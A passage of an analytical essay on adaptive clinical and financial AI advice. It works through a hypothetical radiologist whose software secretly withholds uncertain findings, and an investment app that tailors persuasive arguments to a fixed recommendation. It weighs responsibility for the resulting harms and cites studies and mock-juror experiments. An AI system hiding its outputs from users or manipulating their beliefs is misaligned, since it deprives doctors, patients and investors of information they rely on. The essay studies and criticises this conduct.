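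Under FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, an automated system should keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Hiding uncertain findings is an operating mode in this sense, so Ames's software would fall short of the standard, although the FAA did not write it for hospitals.

Withholding an option can be worse than withholding advice. Ames could have found the bleed by looking harder at the scan, but a cautious investor whose app shows her five of the thirty funds on sale cannot discover the others by studying those five. If she believes she has seen all of them, she isn't really choosing among thirty funds, even if she could buy any of them elsewhere in the app.

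Showing people advice can also make them less free to choose. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 doctors and other medical providers decided how to treat simulated injured children. Some worried that ignoring an AI recommendation in practice could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences. One surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Hiding a doubtful recommendation might leave such doctors freer to use their own judgement, provided they knew that the system sometimes hid recommendations.

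### A fixed label for a changing user

The software's label for Ames treats her way of using advice as a stable trait, but *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026) suggests that it often isn't one. The study, based on 29 interviews with clinicians in different roles, describes five ways of engaging with AI (withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine) rather than a split between adopters and resisters. It finds that clinicians may shift among these five ways depending on the risk, the clinical context and their sense of responsibility.

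The interviews did not concern adaptive systems, but they suggest a problem with any system that gives each doctor a single label. Ames might accept advice too readily on busy nights but check it carefully in a daytime clinic. A system that labelled her based on her night shifts would then withhold findings in the clinic, where she would have used them well. Her profile would also be wrong if she privately consulted a chatbot and entered its answer as her own, because the hospital's software would overestimate how well she does unaided.

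Each time Ames accepts or rejects a suggestion, she is being assessed without knowing it, and her response affects what the software will show her later. Once the software hides its uncertain findings, it gets no new data on how she handles them, so its label for her may remain long after she has changed her habits.

Telling her about the label would let her contest it, but it could also lead her to make worse decisions. If her profile depended only on how often she accepted advice, she could improve it by rejecting some suggestions whether or not they were right, which could harm her patients. She would have less reason to do this if the profile counted both the right advice she rejected and the wrong advice she accepted. That would require knowing which advice had been right, and hospitals often learn that late or never.

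### Whether to test doctors with deliberately wrong advice

Swaroop and colleagues planted deliberately wrong recommendations, called probes, in their game about sick aliens. Probes can identify overreliance much faster than waiting for the system to make mistakes. With a real patient, though, a probe detects overreliance only when a doctor accepts the wrong advice, and accepting it puts the patient at risk. If a hospital gave 200 doctors two probes each and they accepted 40% of them, the test would produce 160 wrong decisions.

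Deliberately misleading advice could do harm even if the software corrected it as soon as the doctor answered, before anyone acted on the decision, and even if better-adapted support later protected many more patients. The correction might come too late in an emergency. It might also fail to undo the effect of the advice, since the pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues moved toward the AI's estimates even when these were poor. Doctors who learned that the software sometimes gave such advice would also have a reason to doubt it when it was right.

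Consent answers only part of the objection. A doctor who agreed in advance to unannounced probes would have less reason to complain of deception, but she cannot accept the risk on her patient's behalf. To ask the patient, the hospital would have to explain that its software might give his doctor deliberately misleading information about him. Few patients would be likely to agree, and an unconscious patient could not consent.

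An investor who manages her own money is in a different position, because she would bear the loss herself and could consent to it. But a provider that can test her with a practice portfolio has little reason to risk her savings.

Jabbour et al. and Mastrianni et al. both showed clinicians wrong AI output in simulated cases, which removed the danger to patients. Jabbour et al. also told participants beforehand that the researchers would withhold some details of the study's purpose. People can consent to being given incomplete information in this way when nobody's treatment depends on their answers.

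The remaining weakness is that a doctor may take more care, or less, when she knows that a case is not real. A hospital could reduce this problem by mixing old scans, with planted errors in the software's findings, into her ordinary work. She would have agreed to the practice beforehand but would not know which scans were old. The patients would already have been treated, so the main drawbacks would be the time she spent and the effort of making sure that nobody acted on her reports. That alternative makes it hard to justify planting errors in the cases of patients who are still waiting for a decision.

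### Loss of skill

Having a system advise and a human decide makes sense only if the human can judge a case without the advice. Doctors may lose some of this ability if they use the system every day. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

Researchers studied colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Across 19 experienced endoscopists, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

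If the AI caused the drop, doctors working without it would have missed every adenoma in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. The drop remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), which makes known differences between patients a less likely explanation but cannot rule out unknown ones.

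*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether such software makes endoscopists better or worse over time. Randomised trials found that it increased detection while doctors used it, but more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned that benefit. The Polish endoscopists may have lost some of their ability to detect adenomas, which is a different harm from the bias that students picked up in Vicente and colleagues' experiment, where they kept repeating an AI's errors after the help had stopped.

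None of this research involved adaptive systems, which could make the problem better or worse. A system that helps the weakest doctors most also gives them the least practice working alone. If their skills then decline, their profiles will show that they need even more help. Ames gets more practice than Byrne at judging doubtful scans unaided, which might preserve her skill. But she will learn little from this practice unless someone tells her which bleeds she missed, and she doesn't know which scans the software was uncertain about.

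### Support for reasoning without a recommendation

If doctors lose skill because they stop working through cases, software that helps them reason but leaves the conclusion to them may be one remedy. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" is misnamed because it gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They point out that most diagnostic errors come from faulty judgement rather than a lack of medical knowledge. For instance, doctors stick to a first impression or settle on a diagnosis before considering all the evidence. A system that supplies another conclusion does not directly address either habit and may reinforce it.

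*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI support in a simulated investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds for a fictional cautious 40-year-old and later revised it twice. In one revision, the AI recommended which funds to buy or sell. In the other, participants first wrote down their plan and their reasons, and the AI, instructed not to recommend particular funds, inserted comments on matters such as risk and overlap between funds. It based these comments on the written plan, not on a stored user profile.

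| | Comments on the user's plan | Recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average number of funds examined | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Trades that the AI may have influenced | 23% | 45% |
| Participants confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Participants satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

The figures for influence are not quite comparable. Reicherts and colleagues counted only trades outside the participant's plan when the AI commented, but when it made recommendations they counted every trade it had suggested, including any the participant would have made anyway. The real gap may therefore be smaller. Satisfaction depended partly on fund prices that the researchers had made up. They ran no significance tests, and participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. Recommendations took half the time and left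 more people confident, which may explain why they are popular.

Support for reasoning can also lead a user to reach a different conclusion from the system's. For another of Sivaraman and colleagues' patients, one display showed a history of heart valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this spent extra time checking it against other signs. They decided that the problem had resolved and that the patient could tolerate more fluid, although the AI would have recommended the opposite. These physicians had considered the evidence themselves, though nobody knows which treatment would have been better for the patient.

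Leaving out the recommendation does not always help. In the experiment with simulated injured children, Mastrianni and colleagues compared no AI support, a running summary of the patient's information, and the same summary followed by a recommendation. Although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement.

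The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had already answered. Several said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider. Ames's software could likewise wait for her own reading, then point to the doubtful area and ask whether it might be blood. That would give her a reason to look again without hiding the finding or telling her what to conclude.

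## Moral responsibility for a decision made on tailored advice

Suppose the overnight delay leaves Dr Ames's patient with lasting brain damage. Ames misread the scan, but her software had found the bleed and hidden it from her because it had classed her as prone to accept wrong advice. The provider built software that could do this, and the hospital adopted it. Any of them might deserve blame, or none. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for two decades, but those discussed here wrote about learning machines or clinical AI in general, not software that profiles its users, so applying their arguments to Ames means extending them.

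### Control and knowledge

Most theories hold people morally responsible only for what they control and understand. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, adds that losing control excuses people only if their own recklessness did not cause the loss, and that ignorance excuses them only if it did not come from negligence. A drunk driver, for example, is still responsible even if he was unable to steer. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes ignorance as culpable when the person should have known better.

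Ames had a good deal of control, since she could see the whole scan, but she lacked knowledge. The invented figures for her case show how much this mattered. If the software never marks a healthy scan with confidence, 10 of the 1,830 unmarked scans on Dr Byrne's screen contain a bleed, or one in 183. On Ames's screen, 30 of 1,930 do, or one in 64. She had every reason to think that her screen worked like his, so the risk of a bleed in an unmarked scan was almost three times what she could reasonably have expected.

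Ames's ignorance was negligent only if she could reasonably have found out. Nothing on the screen indicated that the software was hiding findings, and the manual gave a detection rate that was wrong for her. The case would be different if the hospital had explained the feature in a training session that she skipped. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on clinical decision support, describes a hypothetical clinician who disagrees with an AI's treatment recommendation but follows it anyway because the system has always been right before. That clinician knows what the advice is and has her own reason to doubt it, so she has much less of an excuse than Ames.

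A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still ought to apologise and explain what happened. Giubilini uses the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account, in which people are answerable for an outcome if they helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes no apology, because she had no such obligation.

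Ames resembles the driver. She sent the patient home, and finding bleeds is her job, so she owes him an apology and an account of how she read the scan. But only the hospital or the provider can explain to him why her screen was blank.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it on those terms. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division works because the specification gives the operator control. Matthias then gave five reasons why it fails for machines that learn:

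1. As programming moves from line-by-line code to neural networks and programs that evolve by simulated selection, programmers lose control over the product and can no longer check it for errors.
2. The machine's behaviour depends less on its original program and more on what it encounters in use.
3. To adapt to changing conditions, the machine has to keep learning while people use it, and it learns partly by making mistakes.
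4. Often nobody can supervise it, because it has information that people lack, because it works too fast or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot perform the tasks it wants done.

Matthias concluded that it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a machine does if nobody can control or predict it. In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. Nobody could have predicted this particular wait, and the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

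The provider of Ames's software could say much the same. None of its engineers decided to hide this finding from this doctor. The software labelled her based on her responses to earlier suggestions, so Ames herself was part of the "environment" that shaped its behaviour. Although she was there to supervise the software, it had information she lacked.

The fifth premise fits her case badly. Hospitals may need software that finds bleeds, but they do not need it to secretly hide some of them. Ames's hospital could have given every doctor the screen that Byrne had. If adaptation has left a gap in responsibility here, somebody chose to create it to reduce false alarms.

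Matthias also left more room to hold the manufacturer responsible than his conclusion suggests. In a footnote, he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift if the manual did not properly describe its dangers. Ames could complain of a missing warning on the same grounds.

### Many contributors, and duties accepted in advance

One reply to Matthias is that many people may have contributed to a harm that no single person caused. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, point out that his argument does not transfer directly to decision support, because the doctor still makes the final decision. But if she used the system with due care, they do not hold her responsible for mistakes in data collection or model development that led to a wrong diagnosis. Ethicists use the term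 "problem of many hands" for cases like this, where many people contributed to a harm and it is hard to work out who contributed what.

In Ames's case, someone at the provider made it possible to hide findings, someone decided that all errors would count equally, and someone at the hospital switched the feature on. All of them contributed, but each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. The provider may have expected the hospital to tell its doctors, while the hospital may have assumed that the software would tell them. If so, nobody took on the job of telling Ames, and each person's share of the blame looks small.

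Ammeling and colleagues suggest that people define their responsibilities in advance to prevent this. A hospital could appoint a senior radiologist to approve the rule for hiding findings, make sure doctors know about it, and answer for the bleeds they miss because of it. If she accepted the role but didn't tell the doctors about the rule, she would clearly have failed in her duty.

However, a person can accept a duty without having the means to carry it out. A radiologist who approved the rule based on false figures from the provider would be answerable for the result but hardly to blame. Assigning responsibility in advance can also be unfair. If the manual for Ames's software held clinicians responsible for every decision, as OpenAI does, even a doctor who could neither see nor change the rule would be responsible. An assignment is fair only if the person also gets the information and authority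 the role requires.

### Whether a gap would matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If people can trace the harm to someone who is responsible, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand to blame someone is a mistake, and there is still no gap.

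This may be right about blame, but the patient wants other things too. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher cites, distinguishes five gaps in responsibility. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. Before a harm, nobody may have a duty to prevent it, and people may not be inclined to take responsibility for what their machines do. Even if nobody deserved blame for the hidden finding, the patient could reasonably want an explanation and help with his costs, and the next patient would want someone to be responsible for fixing the software.

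Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist and argues that some are worth having. He starts from tragic choices, in which two moral demands conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old will fail one of them whatever she does. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it themselves and living with it. Each approach has drawbacks. Handing the choice to a machine could reduce them, but only if people accept that nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome. Danaher limits this claim to some cases and adds that some machines make tragic choices harder to bear.

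The rule on Ames's screen involves a conflict, since it trades missed bleeds for false alarms. But it did not relieve her of a painful choice, because she never knew there was one, and she did not hand a decision over to the software. Danaher's argument would better fit a hospital where two patients need the one free intensive-care bed and the doctors have agreed beforehand to let software decide who gets it. People could decide openly, with time to think, how to balance missed bleeds against false alarms, and there is little to gain from leaving nobody responsible for that decision.

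### Whether Ames's past conduct makes her partly to blame

The provider might argue that Ames brought this on herself. The software labelled her because she used to accept wrong suggestions, and it hid the finding because of that label. On this argument, she would have seen the mark if she had been more careful last year.

People are sometimes to blame for a mistake they could no longer avoid, because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he could foresee the danger when he started drinking. The same reasoning applies to Ames only if she was at fault earlier and could have foreseen roughly where that would lead.

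She may not have been at fault. Accepting some wrong advice can be the best policy for a busy doctor whose software is usually right, and the label may rest on a few bad nights. If she was careless, she deserves blame for that and for any harm it did to the patients she was treating then. But she could not have foreseen that careless clicks would remove findings from her screen, because she did not know that the software kept a profile of her.

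It is also odd to blame this harm on the habit for which the software labelled Ames, that of accepting its marks too readily. If the software had shown her this mark, accepting it without a second thought would have saved the patient. Her habit contributed to the harm only because the provider had built software that responded to it by withholding the mark.

If the hospital had instead told her she would stop seeing uncertain findings if she accepted too many wrong ones, she would share some responsibility for the restricted screen. But she would also have known that an unmarked scan was now weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, and might have looked harder at this one.

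Ames could still be to blame for reading the scan badly. Byrne's success does not show that she did, because he had a mark to guide him. It is fairer to compare her reading with what a careful colleague would have found on her screen. In the invented figures, she misses 8 of 20 such bleeds when the findings are hidden. If Byrne would miss about as many under the same conditions, her mistake is an ordinary one, and the two doctors' results differed that night because of their software. If he would miss only two, the hospital should ask whether Ames lacks skill or was in a hurry.

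### An investor whose own values shaped the advice

Ames never intended her behaviour to shape the software's advice, but an investor may. Suppose a woman tells an app that she cares more about growth than security and can afford to lose a third of her savings. The app recommends a portfolio of mostly shares, with a note that a cautious investor would have received a different one. She buys it, and a year later it has lost a quarter of its value.

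She is responsible for this decision in a way that Ames is not responsible for hers. She stated her preference, knew that it affected the recommendation and could have changed it. She had also said she could accept this kind of loss. She may regret the decision, but she has no grounds to complain about the adaptation, provided the app described the risk accurately.

Now suppose that the app would have recommended the same portfolio to anyone, and used her answers only to choose its arguments. It told her that the portfolio suited someone with her taste for growth. It would have told a cautious customer that holding many different shares made the same portfolio safe. The tailored arguments in Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment worked similarly. The investor's values helped cause her decision, but only by making her easier to persuade. Through no fault of her own, she mistakenly believed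 that the portfolio had been chosen to fit her.

The user's values influenced the outcome in both versions, so that influence alone is not enough to determine her responsibility. Her responsibility depends on whether a different answer would have led to a different recommendation and whether she knew how the app used what she told it. An app that inferred her taste for growth from late-night browsing would weaken her responsibility further, because she would have had no chance to correct the inference.

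### Whether whoever chose the rule is to blame

Someone chose a rule that would hide bleeds like this patient's, although the provider did not choose to hide this particular one. In the invented figures, the rule raises the number of bleeds that Ames misses from two to eight. If those eight include the original two, she would have caught the other six without the rule, so there is a 75% chance that the rule caused her to miss this patient's bleed.

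Matthias considered predicting a machine's errors statistically but dismissed the idea. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. This seems too quick. A hospital manager who halves the number of nurses at night can foresee that some patients will suffer, even if she cannot say which ones. She is responsible for the staffing decision, and not having chosen who would suffer is no defence.

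The same holds if nobody wrote the rule by hand. An algorithm might have learned to hide uncertain findings from Ames because she made fewer errors that way. But someone still allowed the algorithm to hide findings and set it to count all errors equally. A company that sells software for finding bleeds should know that missing one is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so ignorance would be a weak excuse.

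People can foresee a harm without deserving blame for it. If false alarms led to risky operations, a careful person might accept a few more missed bleeds to prevent many false alarms, just as health authorities approve vaccines that injure a few people and protect many more. The people who chose that rule would owe an explanation to a patient whose bleed was missed, but they might have done nothing wrong.

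Keeping the rule secret is much harder to justify. A line on the screen saying that the software was hiding uncertain findings would have taken almost no effort to add. It might not have saved this patient, since a similar message did not prevent missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but it would have given Ames a fair chance to adjust. On these facts, most of the blame belongs to whoever decided to hide findings from doctors without telling them. That was the hospital if it received a clear warning from the provider and did not pass it on, or the provider if it never mentioned the feature.

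### The doctor as a crumple zone

In practice, blame may fall on Ames first, because her name is on the report. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisations that built or chose the technology.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that the usual position on clinical AI is unjust to doctors. Developers say that their systems only inform decisions, which leaves the doctor responsible for whatever follows. They distinguish forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty of care, from responsibility for harm that has already happened. In their view, a company that sells a system to influence clinical decisions takes on a forward-looking duty to the patients affected.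 If the company fails in that duty, it is responsible for the resulting harm, provided that it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

Developers act voluntarily, since nobody forces them to sell clinical systems. They may be freer than the doctors who use those systems. Smith and colleagues describe a clinician who would find it hard to refuse to use a system because her hospital has bought it on the advice of a national health body, her insurer expects her to use it, and her patient has asked for it.

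Developers may be unable to predict a particular output of a learning system, but they can predict that some outputs will be wrong and that some clinicians will accept them. Smith and colleagues call such outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable", and they think this is enough to make the developer responsible. Their example is a real model, never used on patients, that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The records showed this only because asthmatics with pneumonia received intensive treatment. If a busy clinician had trusted the model and sent an asthmatic with pneumonia home, both the clinician and the developer could have been to blame.

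A warning to double-check the system's output removes only part of the developer's responsibility. The clinician hears that the system can detect things she cannot, and also that she must catch its mistakes. If she cannot examine its reasoning, she risks blame whether or not she follows its advice. Smith and colleagues therefore want developers, clinicians and institutions to share moral responsibility and the costs of harm. They propose holding a company responsible as a group, because finding the one engineer whose work led to a bad recommendation would be nearly impossible.

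They concede that their argument is weaker if systems can explain themselves. This makes little difference in Ames's case, because the finding that mattered was not on the screen. Neither a clear explanation of every mark shown there nor a warning to check the software's output would have helped her. The case for sharing responsibility is therefore stronger when a system withholds advice than when it openly gives bad advice.

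Others resist any reduction in the doctor's responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) holds that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool, because a tool cannot make ethical judgements. Smith and colleagues could agree, since they want the company to share responsibility but do not say the same of its software. A more serious problem is how much responsibility each party should bear, and *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* observes that few authors have explained how to divide it between clinicians and technologists. In Ames's case, responsibility can at least be matched to what each party controlled. She is responsible for how she read the scan she could see, and those who controlled what she could see are responsible for that.

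### Meaningful human control

A different approach is to ask what a system must be like for people to remain responsible for it. "Meaningful human control" became central to debates about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person who merely approved a machine's targets would have very little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for it, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) applied the idea to responsibility gaps.

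The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system from moment to moment.

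Ames's software fails the tracking condition if her hospital regards a missed bleed as more than six times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital's values would then favour showing her the uncertain findings, but the software would still hide them because it counts both kinds of error equally. It also fails to respond to a relevant fact if Ames has become more careful since it labelled her.

Tracing fails for Ames because she did not know what her software could do. It would succeed for a designer at the provider who understood the rule, knew that it would cause some doctors to miss bleeds, and accepted responsibility for this. If the designer knew the code but thought of the weights as a technical detail, tracing would fail again, because he would not have recognised that he was making a moral decision.

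A rule can meet one condition without meeting the other. A rule that perfectly reflected the hospital's priorities would meet the tracking condition even if nobody remembered approving it. A bad rule that harmed patients would still meet the tracing condition if its designer fully understood it and accepted responsibility for it. There would then be no responsibility gap, because everyone would know whom to blame.

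The investor's app does better in the first version of her story because it responded to her stated preference and she understood how. In the second version, its recommendation didn't respond to anything she had told it.

### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

A person can formally be the decision maker and still contribute little to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They measure causal responsibility with a formula from information theory.

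The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a doctor's report can have several values *x*, each with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A report that is equally likely to say "bleed" or "no bleed" has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always says the same thing has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about her report that remains once one knows *Y*, the system's output. Her causal responsibility is the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

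*Resp*(*X*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

(The paper also prints an expanded form that subtracts *H*(*X*) from the joint entropy of *X* and *Y*. It should subtract *H*(*Y*).)

Suppose software marks half the scans in a batch, and a doctor reports a bleed in exactly those scans. Her reports have an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who knows which scans were marked also knows what she reported, so 0 bits of uncertainty remain and her responsibility is 0 / 1 = 0.

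A second doctor departs from the software in one case out of ten, equally often when there is a mark and when there is none. Half of her reports still say "bleed", so *H*(*X*) is again 1 bit. Given the software's output, she agrees with probability 0.9 and disagrees with probability 0.1, which leaves

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47.

Her responsibility is about 0.47, much higher than one might expect from her 10% rate of disagreement. A doctor whose reports were unrelated to the software's output would score 1.

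Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with help from systems that varied in ability but did not adapt to the individual. The scores they predicted from the abilities of the person and the system correlated strongly with people's actual contributions and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. These people overrode the system too often and so contributed more to the outcome than was best, which shows that a high score is not a sign of good judgement. Douer and Meyer also conclude that someone who works with a far better system will contribute little, even if she formally has a major role.

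The formula measures only how reports vary with the system's output, not why they vary. A doctor who studies every scan and happens to agree with the software each time scores 0, the same as a colleague who agrees without looking at the images. A doctor who always reports the opposite of what the software shows also scores 0. A doctor who rolled a ten-sided die to decide when to disagree would score 0.47, the same as the second doctor described earlier.

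Intention doesn't affect the score either. It is the same whether a doctor overrides the software because she has seen something it missed or because she wants to free up a bed.

The measure is most misleading for Ames. Suppose the software has an uncertain finding on half the scans in a batch and nothing on the rest, and Ames sees no marks on any of them. Because her screen never changes, knowing what it showed doesn't help predict what she reported. As long as she reports at least one bleed and one clear scan, the formula gives her a responsibility of 1. She therefore counts as fully responsible for the decisions in which the software hid its findings. The formula has no term for what she knew about the hidden findings, or for the person who decided to hide them.

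## Whom people blame when advised decisions go wrong

Dr Ames may deserve little blame for the bleed that her software hid, but her patient, a jury or Ames herself could still blame her. Her responsibility depends on what she controlled and what she could have known, but people judge it by what they believe about those things, and they may know only that she signed the report. Their beliefs affect whether a patient sues and how a jury decides.

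*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for unintended harm depends on who had an obligation to prevent it and who was able to. These conditions are close to the philosophical conditions for responsibility. With an adaptive system, though, an observer often cannot tell who was able to prevent the harm. Almost none of the experiments below involved systems that adapt to their users, so most of what they suggest about such systems is inference.

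### Feeling responsible with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight, the drone got into difficulty, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants all six actions were available, while for others a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action, but there was no correct action on the tenth flight, and every choice led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

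People with a single option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract also reports no difference in ratings of the AI system, but its results section reports a significant difference between one option and six.

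Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the appearance of choice seems to have been enough. Nobody had a meaningful choice on the last flight. Six buttons gave participants no more power to save the drone than one did, but participants with six could believe that another button would have worked.

Their earlier results may also have affected whom they blamed. People with one option made better decisions on the first nine flights, because the only action they could select was the right one. The others had made more mistakes by the time of the final crash, and may have seen it as another mistake of their own.

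### When only some users lose options

A system might narrow the choices only for users it has classed as prone to accept wrong advice. If it leaves them one option, they will probably feel less responsible than colleagues who do the same job with a full list. This may make them less careful, although the drone experiment did not test that. They could still refuse that option, but participants in the experiment rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

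In the experiment, only cutting the list from six actions to one improved decisions, but people left with one option felt less responsible. They did not hold the developer more responsible. Cutting the list to two did not reduce felt responsibility, but it did not detectably improve decisions either, so a designer cannot easily avoid the trade-off by leaving two options.

The participants could see which actions the AI had greyed out. Ames cannot see that her software has hidden anything, so she would probably feel as responsible for her reading as Dr Byrne does for his. A provider that wanted users to keep feeling responsible would therefore have a reason to hide its restrictions, or to leave a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

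### Jurors and the order of reading

Jurors' judgment of a doctor can depend on the procedure the doctor followed as well as the result. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 282 people act as jurors in an invented malpractice case in which a radiologist had not reported an abnormality flagged by an AI system. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of the jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output.

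If half the jurors judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point gap runs from about 11 to 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The jurors' reasons are less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that they may have rewarded a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. But this radiologist disagreed with the machine, which was right. In the version with two readings, the radiologist missed the abnormality twice, the second time with the AI pointing to it, and the jurors were still more lenient. They seem to have judged the radiologist's care more than the accuracy of the reading.

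This creates a problem for adaptive support, which may decide which users see advice before answering. Under the policies that Swaroop and colleagues tested, careful users sometimes had to answer first in situations where overreliers saw the advice immediately. If a hospital used a similar policy, some radiologists would read a scan both before and after seeing the advice, and others only after. If a radiologist from each group missed the same abnormality, jurors might judge the one who read the scan only after seeing the advice more harshly, even though the software had chosen that procedure.

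The experiment applies less directly to Ames, whose software showed her nothing. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI fails to detect the abnormality. Ames's case is more unusual because her software did detect it. A juror who heard only that "the AI found the bleed" might imagine a mark on her screen and blame her for ignoring it.

### What a short case can show about real verdicts

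Mock jurors read a brief summary, usually alone, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony from competing experts and then argue with one another, so 53% of individuals finding fault does not mean 53% of juries would. Details a summary leaves out may also matter. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) reports that, in an earlier experiment about AI in radiology, how potential jurors learned about the AI affected the legal outcome.

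In some countries, such as Germany, laypeople are also the wrong people to ask because courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore presented the same case to 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the case, a cancer patient was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

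When the AI recommended the standard dose, US laypeople rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 on average and one who rejected it at 4.74. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. The physicians were more lenient throughout, but both groups rated the doctor about 0.7 points lower for rejecting the advice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, ratings did not detectably differ in any group between doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it.

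This is some reassurance that lay samples can show how experts will lean, at least for this case. The evidence is weaker than the sample sizes suggest, because the analysis excluded nearly half of the 2,291 US adults who took part for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The AI in the case tailored its advice to the patient, so every doctor would have received the same recommendation. If it had tailored its advice to the doctor, it would be harder to say what "other reasonably careful doctors" would have done, since they might have received different advice.

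### When the AI catches the adviser's mistake

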